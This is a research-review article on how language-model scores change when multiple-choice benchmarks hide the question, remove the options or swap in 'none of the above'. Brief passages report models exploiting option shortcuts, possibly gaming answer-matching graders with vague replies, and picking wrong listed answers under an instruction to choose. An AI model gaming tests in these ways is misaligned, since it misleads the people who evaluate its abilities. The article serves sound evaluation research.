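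The contrast between 83% and 9% is not strong evidence that models succeed by guessing the question. In a regression on the ARC results, trying to guess the question had no detectable effect on whether a model answered correctly (p = 0.906). A model that has chosen the right answer is also likely to produce a question that matches the hidden one, however it made the choice. One list was oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Someone who picked trees at random and then had to invent a question would probably ask "Which of these is a renewable resource?" Someone who picked aluminium would ask about metals, and the question wouldn't match.

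One model's reasoning about this list also shows how hard it is to separate guessing the question from looking for the odd one out. The model first noticed that trees were the only renewable resource and aluminium the only metal. It then thought of a question for each and chose trees because questions about renewable resources seemed more common.

### What the written reasoning can show

One researcher labelled the strategies in 180 pieces of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B produced on ARC questions. Half had led to the correct answer and half to a wrong one. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them and agreed 93% of the time. The researchers counted four strategies as drawing on real skill: recalling facts about the options, rejecting inaccurate ones, describing patterns among them, and guessing the question. The fifth was using shallow cues, such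 as choosing the "messiest" number. Models used shallow cues, but less often than the other strategies. On ARC, reasoning that used a shallow cue was more likely to end in a wrong answer (p = 0.002). On MMLU, none of the strategies predicted whether the model answered correctly.

All this depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model chose. The researchers ran three checks:

- They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict.
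- They asked GPT-5 to work out from the reasoning alone which option the model had picked. It succeeded more than 90% of the time.
- They tampered with 42 questions that the models had got right, for example by listing the key twice or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

Passing these checks doesn't prove much, though failing any of them would have been a bad sign. A model that chose an option because it was the longest, then made up a respectable reason, would pass the first two, because it would give the same answer with and without reasoning and its reasons would point to that answer. The third check comes closest to testing what causes a choice, but a duplicated option is easy to notice and mention. A slight difference in length or tone may influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers call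 the reasoning "soft evidence", which seems right. It shows that models can describe legitimate ways to reach the keyed answer, but not what share of the 55.7% came from each.

Editing the options gives firmer evidence. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove in the exothermic question, Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to the new odd one out, as expected from its written reasoning.

### Do models use the shortcut when they can see the question?

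Suppose that a model scores 90% on a normal test and 55% with the questions hidden. The model can reach 55% using only the list of answers, but 55 of its 90 points on the normal test did not necessarily come from the list, because it may be able to answer all of those questions properly when it sees them. Finding out whether it relied on the list in the normal test would take another experiment.

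Researchers in natural language inference debated this earlier. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a classifier had labelled correctly without the full context, and rewrote the context so that a different label became correct. A model relying on giveaways in the unchanged text would have kept the old label, but models trained on complete examples mostly used the new context. Elazar and colleagues then tested more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on such giveaways, depending on the task and data.

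Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, adapted the idea to multiple choice. They searched six collections of science and commonsense questions for pairs that could share the same two options but have different correct answers. One pair shared the options "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignores the question must give the same answer to both, so it gets one right and scores 50%. A model that ranked high on the original benchmark because of shortcuts should rank lower on these pairs.

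None of the 12 models tested dropped much. Their rankings on the original questions and on the 820 paired ones had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 or 0.91 (1 means the order is identical), depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt.

This is good evidence that shortcuts didn't determine which of those models ranked highest. It is weaker evidence of how much shortcuts raised the scores, because the order would stay the same if every model gained ten points from reading the list. The models that ranked higher tended to do better without the question, so on the original benchmark, shortcuts and the ability to answer the question would have favored the same models. The models are also old, from the time of LLaMA-2 and the first Gemma.

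Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, tried to measure the list's influence on each decision. They take the model's two highest-scoring options, x₁ and x₂, and compare their scores S (usually log-probabilities) with the question present and with a blank in its place:

Δ_choice = S(x₁, blank) − S(x₂, blank)

Δ_question = [S(x₁, question) − S(x₂, question)] − Δ_choice

Δ_choice is the lead that x₁ has before the model sees the question, and Δ_question is what the question adds to that lead. A decision is choice-sensitive if Δ_choice is larger than Δ_question. In tests on open models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 20–40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the model saw the full list, and 50–60% were when the testing program scored each option separately as a continuation of the question. Larger models were usually less choice-sensitive, especially with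 separate scoring, and so were models trained to follow instructions.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the options drive a large share of models' decisions, but their measure combines two different situations. If x₁ leads by 0.6 without the question and by 1.0 with it, the question has added 0.4. That is less than 0.6, so the decision counts as choice-sensitive even though the question also favours x₁. If x₁ instead leads by 1.5 without the question and by 1.0 with it, the question favours x₂, but the list has a larger effect and the model still chooses x₁. Only the second case fits the worry that models ignore the question, and the 20–60% figure includes both.

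Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also read what their models wrote when the question was visible. The models still made shallow remarks, but usually after solving the problem. On a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one model wrote that some options were too fast for a turtle. This fits the view that capable models use shallow cues to check their answers, though the evidence is the same weak kind as before.

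### Is a high score without the question a flaw?

On a strict view, any score above chance without the question counts against a benchmark. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video tests, applies the same standard to models that see the question and options but no video: "Any performance above random chance is indicative of benchmark shortcutting". Chandak and colleagues similarly doubt how far a model's normal score reflects an ability to answer questions if it can also score above chance without knowing what the question is.

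Balepur, Desai and Rudinger reply that a choices-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark or a model is flawed, because the score doesn't show how the model succeeded. For example, a model that picks out the only true statement among four about plate tectonics, without seeing the question, has used its knowledge of geology.

How to interpret the score depends on what the tester has hidden. A video test is meant to measure whether a model can understand what happens in a video, and a model can't show that without seeing the video. The same is true of the 51% on MMMU-Pro without the images. A science exam tests knowledge stored in the model, and the question only determines which piece of it to use. The strict view is therefore convincing for videos and images but too harsh for a list of scientific statements.

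*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, gives some reason to examine how models succeed. On the normal test, models did much better on items they could also answer without seeing the question. But they did slightly worse on items the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut than on the rest. The first result may only mean that easy items are easy whether or not the question is shown. If so, deleting every item a model can answer without the question would remove many sound but easy items along with the faulty ones.

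However, if a score is supposed to predict how a model will do without options, it makes little difference whether the help from the list was shallow or sophisticated. Guessing a hidden question from four options takes impressive inference, but that skill doesn't help a model that is given no options.

Both sides would presumably want to repair a question whose cue is shallow. The original exothermic list breaks the standard test-writing rule that options should be alike in kind. If a gas stove replaces the engine, a pupil who knows that burning gas gives off heat can still find the answer, but a model can no longer find it by looking for the non-kitchen item. This one example doesn't show how far such repairs would lower a whole benchmark's choices-only score.

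A choices-only score at chance doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts either. Ovcharov's test found no choices-only signal in LEXam, another legal benchmark, where every option is a short reference to something in the question and so means little by itself. Cao and colleagues found that models scored near chance on algebra, where the options are mostly similar-looking numbers. But a model that sees the question can still work backwards from those numbers, and a choices-only test can't detect this because it hides the question. To detect it, a tester has to keep the question and remove the options.

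## How far do scores fall when the options are removed?

Removing the options turns a selection benchmark into a free-response test on the same questions. Scores can fall a long way. *From Small to Large* reports an average drop of 31 points on medical exams. But some of that drop would occur even if models never used a shortcut. A model without options can't pick the right one by luck, a grader may reject a correct reply, and some questions make no sense without their options. Researchers need more than two versions of the test to separate these causes.

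### The same questions in several formats

Raman and colleagues ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Some, such as MMLU, began as multiple choice. Others, such as MATH and the school word problems in GSM8K, began as free response. Different researchers had later added options to these, based on wrong answers from 60 open models.

Raman and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions to free response by removing the options and deleting questions that depended on them. They deleted questions that referred to the options, for example with "which of the following", and those that were unfinished sentences for an option to complete. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They scored free responses only on questions whose answers a program could check by comparing numbers or algebraic expressions.

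The main formats differ in what the model can see while it reasons:

| Format | Visible during reasoning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | Question and options | Picks an option |
| Free response | Question only | Writes an answer |
| Reasoning first | Question only, with options shown afterwards | Picks an option |
| Choices-only | Options only | Picks an option |

All models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 30 to 40 points higher on ordinary multiple choice than on free response. The gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, whose size is undisclosed, had less room to gain from having options because it already scored 77.34% without them.

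### How much of the gap is guessing?

The formula behind the chance-corrected score also predicts how much guessing should add. If a model scores F in free response and guesses blindly on the questions it doesn't know, its expected score with four options is

0.75F + 0.25.

Raman and colleagues call anything above this score exploitation. A model that scores 55% without options should reach about 66% with them by guessing on the rest. If it scores 90% with options, guessing explains 11 points of the 35-point gap but not the other 24.

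The same calculation applies to the medical exams in *From Small to Large*, where all the questions asked in both formats had four options. Blind guessing would raise the average free-response score from 50.9% to 63.2%. The models averaged 82.3% with options, so guessing explains about 12 points of the fall and leaves 19 unexplained. The best free-response model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 24 points when the options were removed, or 15 after adjusting for guessing. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, lost 40, or 25 after the adjustment.

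Guessing also explains another of the study's findings. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by an average of 13.4 points without options, but by only 10.1 with them. Blind guessing alone would shrink a 13.4-point lead to 10.05 points, because it multiplies every difference by 0.75. *From Small to Large* correctly warns that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are, but the narrower lead is not evidence that small models rely more on shortcuts.

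Exploitation scores are hard to compare between strong models. Nearly all the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested scored above 90% with options, so differences in their exploitation scores mostly reflected differences in their free-response scores. The three highest exploitation scores among reasoning models came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. o3's exploitation score could not have exceeded 17 points, because guessing would have raised its free-response score from 77% to 83%.

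### Reasoning first, options afterwards

Free-response scores can also be too low because the grading program rejects correct answers. The program used by Raman and colleagues rounds the correct answer to as many decimal places as the model gives and then requires an exact match. If the answer is 2.71828, a model that writes 2.7183 gets credit, but one that cuts the number off at 2.7182 does not. If the options were shown, both models would probably choose 2.71828.

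The reasoning-first format avoids most of this problem. The model works out an answer without options, then sees the list and must pick a letter immediately. Some models reached the right answer and then picked the wrong letter. Raman and colleagues therefore counted a question as correct if either the written answer or the letter was right, and called the result super-scored accuracy.

They then asked whether models still did better when they saw the options from the start. Let M be accuracy on ordinary multiple choice, S the super-scored accuracy and C the choices-only accuracy. Their measure can be written as

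(M − S) − (C − 1/N).

The first part, M − S, is the gain from having the options during reasoning. Subtracting the second part, C minus the chance score, removes whatever the model could gain from the options alone. If M is 85%, S is 70% and C is 35% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, the result is 15 − 10 = 5 points.

This test is fairly demanding because super-scoring gives the model two chances, and subtracting the choices-only gain removes credit even for questions the model could have answered properly. The result was still positive for all but one of the models tested this way. But a few models without reasoning training scored below chance when the question was hidden, which makes their choices-only gain negative, so subtracting it raises their result.

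Most reasoning models can't be stopped from reasoning again when they pick a letter, so this format doesn't isolate the effect for them. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are an exception because users can switch their reasoning off. With reasoning off for the second step, they gained more from seeing the options early than any of the models without reasoning training.

The options alone explain only a small part of the reasoning models' advantage, and the larger gains require both the question and the options. Given only the options, every reasoning model did better than every model without reasoning training, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, scored only 13 points above chance.

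Chandak and colleagues describe one way this can happen. On multiple-choice questions, models typically try to solve the problem first. If their answer isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. Without the options, they would not have this sign of a mistake. Checking an answer against the list is legitimate, but it depends on the test-writer having supplied the right answer.

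Reasoning models may benefit more from trying again than from picking the nearest option. Picking the nearest option fitted only about 23% of the cases in which they needed the options to answer correctly, and chance could produce a similar figure because one of the four options must be nearest. The figure was above 80% for two small Gemma 3 models without reasoning training, so picking the nearest option may explain much of their improvement.

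Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is still a good guide to performance without options if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the list. Their evidence comes mainly from questions with short, checkable answers. A wrong number is easy to notice when it isn't on the list, so seeing the options while reasoning may raise scores less on questions answered in prose.

### Taking the right answer off the list

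Raman and colleagues also ran a "none of the above" test to see how much the models depended on the correct answer being listed. They shuffled the options, so the new one might not come last, and they worded it "No other option is correct". On a four-option benchmark, it replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest.

When the question was hidden, reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time and other models chose it 30% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. The reasoning models often wrote that this must be a trick question. Their lead over the other models when shown only the choices fell from 12.6 points to 5.3.

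In another version, reasoning models first answered in free response, then reasoned again with the altered list. Most scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice. A DeepSeek R1 model with 70 billion parameters was right 85% of the time when it chose "No other option is correct" (its precision), but it chose that option on only 58% of the questions where that was the correct answer (its recall).

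Raman and colleagues take this to mean that the model's ordinary score depended partly on the key being listed, and that the model wasn't simply biased toward the new option. The 42% also matters in practice, because a model used outside an exam may be given a list with no good option on it. Alibaba's QwQ-32B chose the new option less accurately, with a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.36.

Harder distractors don't reliably stop models from finding answers using the options alone. When shown only the options, most models scored lower, after correcting for chance, on MMLU-Pro, which has more and harder distractors, than on MMLU. But two Mistral models scored higher. Because this comparison hid the questions, it doesn't show how harder distractors change the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores.

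Raman and colleagues add in their lay summary that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading sign of the mistake it made. On MMLU's counting question, for example, forgetting to count both ends gives 75, but a model that got 70 through a different mistake might also pick 75 because it is the closest option. A researcher who counted the models choosing 75 would then overestimate how many forgot to count both ends.

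### People lose points too

People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall one, so part of the fall may not be specific to language models. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions that each have a multiple-choice and a free-response version. Without options, the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B fell by an average of 39.4 points, while people's scores fell by 22.3 points.

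The extra 17 points suggest that the models depended more on the list than people did. But the size of the fall also depends partly on how much a test-taker knows. On a four-option test, someone who knows nothing and guesses loses 25 points on average when the options are removed, while someone who knows every answer loses none. A fair comparison therefore requires both groups' scores in both formats. All three models are also old by current standards.

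In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues hid more and more of each question. With the whole question hidden, the models still averaged 6.7 points above chance on multiple choice, and GPT-4o scored 37.3%. The models' free-response scores were close to zero, as expected with neither a question nor options to read. Those scores don't measure how well the models answer free-response questions they can read.

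However, *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat training, reports that several studies found models did worse on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. The review also contrasts these multiple-choice questions with "single-choice" ones, which suggests that some of them had more than one right option. Finding every right option can be harder than writing one acceptable answer.

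### Questions that need their options

*From Small to Large* measured its 31-point fall by giving the models all 2,576 questions from three exam collections, both with and without the options. Nobody could fairly be expected to answer some of these questions without the options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". A dentist could give many true statements about that tooth, but only one would match the answer key.

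It is unclear how many questions can't be answered without their options. GPT-5.6 Luna got 65.9% right without them, so at least about two thirds must be answerable. The other third will include questions that were too hard for it. But human annotators working with Chandak and colleagues checked whether questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate science questions, were specific enough without the options and had only one correct answer. More than half failed, and science and mathematics questions were more likely to pass than those in other subjects.

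Deleting unsuitable questions makes the comparison fairer but changes what the test covers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) rewrites many of them instead. Only questions that can be answered from their own text become free response. If the original options combine several statements, as in "1 and 3 are true", the model has to list all the true statements. The statements still appear in the question, but the model can no longer rule out a combination by finding one false statement in it. These and similar changes covered 68% of the original questions.

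A question can also make sense without options but have several good answers. In the thyroid case from MMLU, a grader given only the answer key could mark a surgeon wrong for mentioning the parathyroid glands instead of a vessel.

### Training and answer extraction

Models trained on multiple choice may do worse without options because open questions are unfamiliar. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that switching to open questions significantly changed performance, with a small-to-moderate effect. Two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, did worse, which the study attributes to their training on multiple choice. But m1, a third model with similar training, did not show this drop.

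*From Small to Large* suggests a similar explanation for Google's two MedGemma models, whose scores fell further than any other model's across all three collections combined. But on MedBullets, a set of practice cases for US licensing exams, MedGemma 4B's drop was close to average. Medical training may make a model depend more on the options, but these results don't show that it always does.

Models can also lose points because a grading program can't find the answer in their reply. In tests with *MediQAl*, a set of French medical questions, some smaller reasoning models trained on DeepSeek's output made up their own options for open questions while they reasoned. They then sometimes answered with just a letter, which a grader can't interpret without seeing those options.

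The grading method can change which model ranks first. On *MediQAl*'s open questions, a language-model grader gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 82 and DeepSeek-R1 74. Two older measures, which count the words and phrases a reply shares with the reference answer, ranked DeepSeek-R1 first. Such measures can give a low score to a correct paraphrase and a high score to a wrong answer that uses the expected words.

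### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues propose grading free responses by answer matching. They start with questions that are clear without options and have one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. The model being tested receives only the question and writes a reply. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and checks whether the reply means the same thing as the reference answer. The score is the share of replies that match.

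Grading without a reference answer is much harder, because the grader has to solve the problem itself. On MATH, Chandak and colleagues compared several methods with a program that checks mathematical answers reliably. They measured agreement with Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher | 0.97 |
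| DeepSeek-V3 grading without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Giving the grader the reference answer mattered more than the grader's size. The tiny Qwen3 model with a reference did far better than DeepSeek-V3 without a reference, even though DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the checking program, the model had picked the correct option but couldn't produce the right answer itself.

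Judging each option separately gave almost the same overall accuracy as free response, but the two agreed only moderately on individual questions. A format can therefore give the right average without correctly identifying which problems the model can solve. The comparison somewhat favours matching, because matching and the checking program grade the same replies. The multiple-choice methods require new responses from the model, whose performance may vary between attempts.

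People graded 800 free-form replies from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They could search the web and spent more than a minute on each reply. Recent large models that checked replies against a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models that graded without a reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong replies.

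*From Small to Large* is a later test with newer models. It used Claude Sonnet 5 as the matcher, and a veterinarian reviewed 50 of the matcher's verdicts, half of them rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called none wrong. If no rejection in a random sample of 25 is wrong, the true rate of wrong rejections is probably below about 11%. About half of all free responses were rejected, so wrong rejections could account for at most 5 or 6 points of the 31-point fall.

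That estimate has two limits. The veterinarian saw each verdict and its reason before judging it, which could have encouraged agreement. And even a matcher that compares replies with the key perfectly can reject other good answers, because it is instructed only to check for a match.

### What remains after filtering

Chandak and colleagues give a cleaner estimate of how much the options help. They used filtered questions and graded the free responses by answer matching, so ambiguous questions and crude grading shouldn't affect the result much. On GPQA-Diamond, scores still fell by more than 20 points across the models tested, and the best model got about 60% in free response.

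Guessing would raise that model's score from 60% to 70% on a four-option test. Its multiple-choice score must have been above 80%, so guessing leaves more than 10 points unexplained. These could come from elimination or other shortcuts, from noticing a mistake when its answer isn't listed, or from recognising something the model couldn't recall.

Removing the options also changed the rankings. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models moved down, among them WizardLM 2 and a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Chandak and colleagues think the models that moved up may have benefited from being developed for chat, where users rarely supply a list. Rankings can change like this, especially among models with similar scores, even when the two kinds of score are highly correlated overall, as they were on hospital records (0.948).

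Answer matching needn't cost more than multiple choice. Across 17 models, most of the expense came from generating the replies, which were longer when the models had options, partly because they tried again when their first answer wasn't listed. The matcher added little to the cost, and with Llama-4-Scout as the matcher, the whole test cost less than multiple choice. The rankings stayed much the same with three different matchers, and Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers.

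Answer matching works less well when a question has many correct answers, unless the test-writer can list most of them. It is also a poor fit for translation, summaries, computer programs and mathematical proofs, where two good replies may look completely different. Some of these replies are easier to check directly, for example by running the program.

A model might also game the matcher by giving a vague reply or several answers. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for this, and they warn that developers will optimise their models for whatever test people use. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

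## What happens when no listed option is right, or several are?

On an ordinary selection benchmark, exactly one option is right, and the model can answer on that assumption. Researchers can remove this guarantee openly by telling the model that the list may contain no right option, or several. The model then has to judge whether each option is correct, because picking the best one on the list is no longer enough.

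### What the guarantee is worth

An MMLU question about how many numbers there are from 25 to 100 has the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. A test-taker can reach 76 without counting, by rejecting 22 and 23 as far too small and 75 as a likely trap.

Suppose "none of the above" replaces one of the four options at random. If it replaces 22, a test-taker who rejects 75 and 23 still has to count to decide between 76 and "none of the above". If it replaces 76, they have to be sure enough of their count to reject 75.

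The change can also lower the score of a model that uses no shortcut. Suppose a model gives 76, the right answer, a 40% chance of being right, 75 a 10% chance, and some number not on the list a 50% chance. On the ordinary test it picks 76 and gets the mark. If "none of the above" replaces 22, it picks that instead and loses the mark, though it still gives 76 a 40% chance. So a lower score on a "none of the above" test shows that the model benefited from the guarantee that a listed option was right, but not that it was eliminating options or recalling a memorised answer.

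### How often "none of the above" should be right

Let r be the share of questions in which "none of the above" replaces the key. In the rest it replaces a distractor. A model that always chooses it scores r. A model that never chooses it, and guesses among the other N − 1 options, scores

(1 − r)/(N − 1).

Both scores equal the chance score, 1/N, when r = 1/N. On a four-option test, "none of the above" should therefore be right a quarter of the time, which is the rate Raman and colleagues used. A tester can get this rate by replacing one option at random with "none of the above" in each question, because the replaced option will be the correct answer in 1/N of the questions.

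Depending on how often "none of the above" is right, a benchmark can reward a model just for choosing it more often. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary questions. The most successful training method raised accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. Tam and colleagues give the two cases equal weight, so the average rises by ten points, from 46.3% to 56.2%. If the cases where "none of the above" is right get a weight of one quarter instead, the average rises from 55.2% to 55.5%. The training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to choose "none of the above".

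### How far scores fall

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaced a random option with "None of the above" in seven popular benchmarks. The scores of 18 open models fell by an average of 12.1 points, from about 71%. A model that scored 71% on a four-option test and then ignored the new option would lose up to 18 points, because it would fail every question whose correct answer had been removed. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.7 points, more than it would have lost by ignoring the new option, so it probably also did worse on questions that still listed the correct answer.

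Larger models did not lose less. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only 7.3 points, which Elhady and colleagues attribute to better reasoning. But when they had models reason in writing on MMLU and two of its variants, the average fall shrank only from 5.6 points to 5.2. It shrank from 5.0 points to 3.3 for the six instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow requests, while some of the base models, which had not had this training, lost more than they had without written reasoning.

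A medical study that drew more attention used a different design. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the key in every one with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right answer, and 68 questions passed. Six models answered both versions of these questions, reasoning in writing each time:

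| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with key replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These drops aren't comparable with the much smaller ones in *WiCkeD*, because *WiCkeD* removes the correct option from at most about a quarter of the questions on a four-option test, while Bedi and colleagues removed it from all of them. If a model fails half of the questions whose correct option is missing, its score falls far more on Bedi and colleagues' test.

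The results show that some models with exam scores above 80% often choose a wrong treatment or diagnosis when the right one is missing. Bedi and colleagues go further, arguing that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. That claim is too strong, because a doctor may be able to tell which of the listed treatments is best without being sure that it is good enough. With only 68 questions, the individual figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall, for example, runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

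"None of the other answers" was right every time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. The score is the rate at which a model chose that option, and it can't show whether the model detected that the right answer was missing or just tends to choose "none".

### Is the new option itself the problem?

The opposite preference can also distort such a test. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answer with "none of the others" in more than 13,000 MMLU questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9%, below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing. They suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer. They also conclude that such models rely almost entirely on memory, but a model that simply avoids the option could also score 9%.

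Tam and colleagues ran a control on 28 models. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, scores stayed close to normal and the models kept almost the same ranking. When it replaced the correct answer, scores typically dropped by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. So merely listing the unusual wording does not confuse models. The control doesn't rule out a bias against choosing it, though, because a model that never chose the option would also do well when it was wrong and badly when it was correct.

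There is some evidence that models are reluctant to choose "none of the above". *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos and found that they usually gave this option almost no probability, even when it was right. They were about as confident in a wrong option as they had been in the right one when it was listed. Tam and colleagues found that wording also matters. GPT-4o mini scored 49.4% when the option read "None options are correct" and 37.6% when it read "Answer not found".

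People also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 on such questions. A 20-point drop is therefore weak evidence that a test-taker can't reason.

### Second-best answers

Removing the best answer may leave another that is arguably right. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and the other options include "an embryo". If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", choosing "an embryo" is defensible, since the embryo is the stage just before the fetus.

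Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find these questions and left them unchanged, about 20% of MMLU. On a hand-checked sample, the classifier caught nearly 99% of them. Bedi and colleagues relied on their clinician. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o choose suitable questions, but its decisions matched people's on only 72.4% of a sample of 200, so many arguable questions may have stayed in.

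This might help explain why Tam and colleagues found the smallest falls in mathematics and some of the largest in business ethics. A second-best answer is often defensible in ethics but rarely in arithmetic. Their own explanation is that a model can calculate a sum first and then find that its answer isn't listed, whereas in ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. Both explanations could be true.

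### Questions the model had already solved

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and filtered out those where another option might be right. They removed the correct option from 1,118 questions and let models answer "ABSTAIN". The prompt told models to abstain if no option was valid, and explained that a right answer scored 4 points, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 0. For each model, they analyzed only the questions it had answered correctly in all three runs on the original version.

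Even on these, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the larger commercial models, at 9.1%. The small GPT-4.1 nano chose a wrong option 45.5% of the time. On a smaller set of MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini did so 42.2% of the time.

This is better evidence than an overall fall in accuracy, because these models had reliably picked the right answer when it was listed. It suggests that some of their success depended on the answer being listed, or that they reached the right answer but chose a listed option anyway. Like Bedi and colleagues' test, this one has the weakness that a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

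The penalty was also too small to make guessing irrational. If a model thinks its best option has a probability p of being right, its expected gain from choosing it is 4p − (1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above 20%. Doubling the penalty raises this threshold to 33%, so a model that weighed the odds should abstain more often. But changing the penalty from half a point to two points moved the rate of wrong choices by no more than 1.5 percentage points for any model. Telling models plainly that there might be no valid option had a much larger effect, cutting the rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 31.2% to 9.1%.

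### When the instructions say to choose

Some tests offer no way to decline. In *Wait, that’s not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to "respond solely with A or B". One question was 0 + 0, with 1 and 4 as the options. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum anyway. In some runs, the researchers told the model that the answer might not be listed, and in others they told it that it must choose.

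| Model | Warned | No hint | Told it must choose | Accuracy with one right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49% | 40.9% | 33.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% | 100% |
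| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 30% | 12% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after human-feedback training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o can obviously add 0 and 0, but it obeyed the instruction to choose. Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt made Claude 3.5 Sonnet go from almost never objecting to almost always objecting, so its failures without the warning can't have been because it was unable to see that both answers were wrong. Any test that tells models to choose and gives them no way to say "neither" measures obedience as well as judgment.

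Góral and colleagues conclude that training a model to be helpful can make it less likely to question what it is asked. The Qwen models fit this conclusion, but DeepSeekMath recovered completely after further training on human feedback. The base models may also have succeeded without evaluating the options. A base model mostly continues text, and the natural continuation of a sum is its answer, so it may write "0" because it is not following the instruction.

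Bigger base models did better. With no hint, Qwen2.5's score rose from 40.9% at 7 billion parameters to 80% at 14 billion. The trend was less regular among Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models, which scored 0% at 8 billion, 60% at 70 billion and 42.5% at 405 billion. Letting models reason in writing also helped a lot. Of 50 people who took a similar test with three trick questions among 27 ordinary ones, 14 spotted none of the three.

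How often a model answers unanswerable questions can depend on how it is allowed to decline. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, deleted the right answers to two out of every five questions about a passage. When "none of these" was printed as an option, Qwen3-32B still answered 52% of the unanswerable questions. It answered 78% when only the instructions mentioned that it could say "none", and 99% in a third format, where it had to match all five questions to one long shared list of options. The drawback of printing the option was that the model also declined 11% of the questions that did have an answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash varied much less, answering between 10% and 17% of the unanswerable questions in all three formats.

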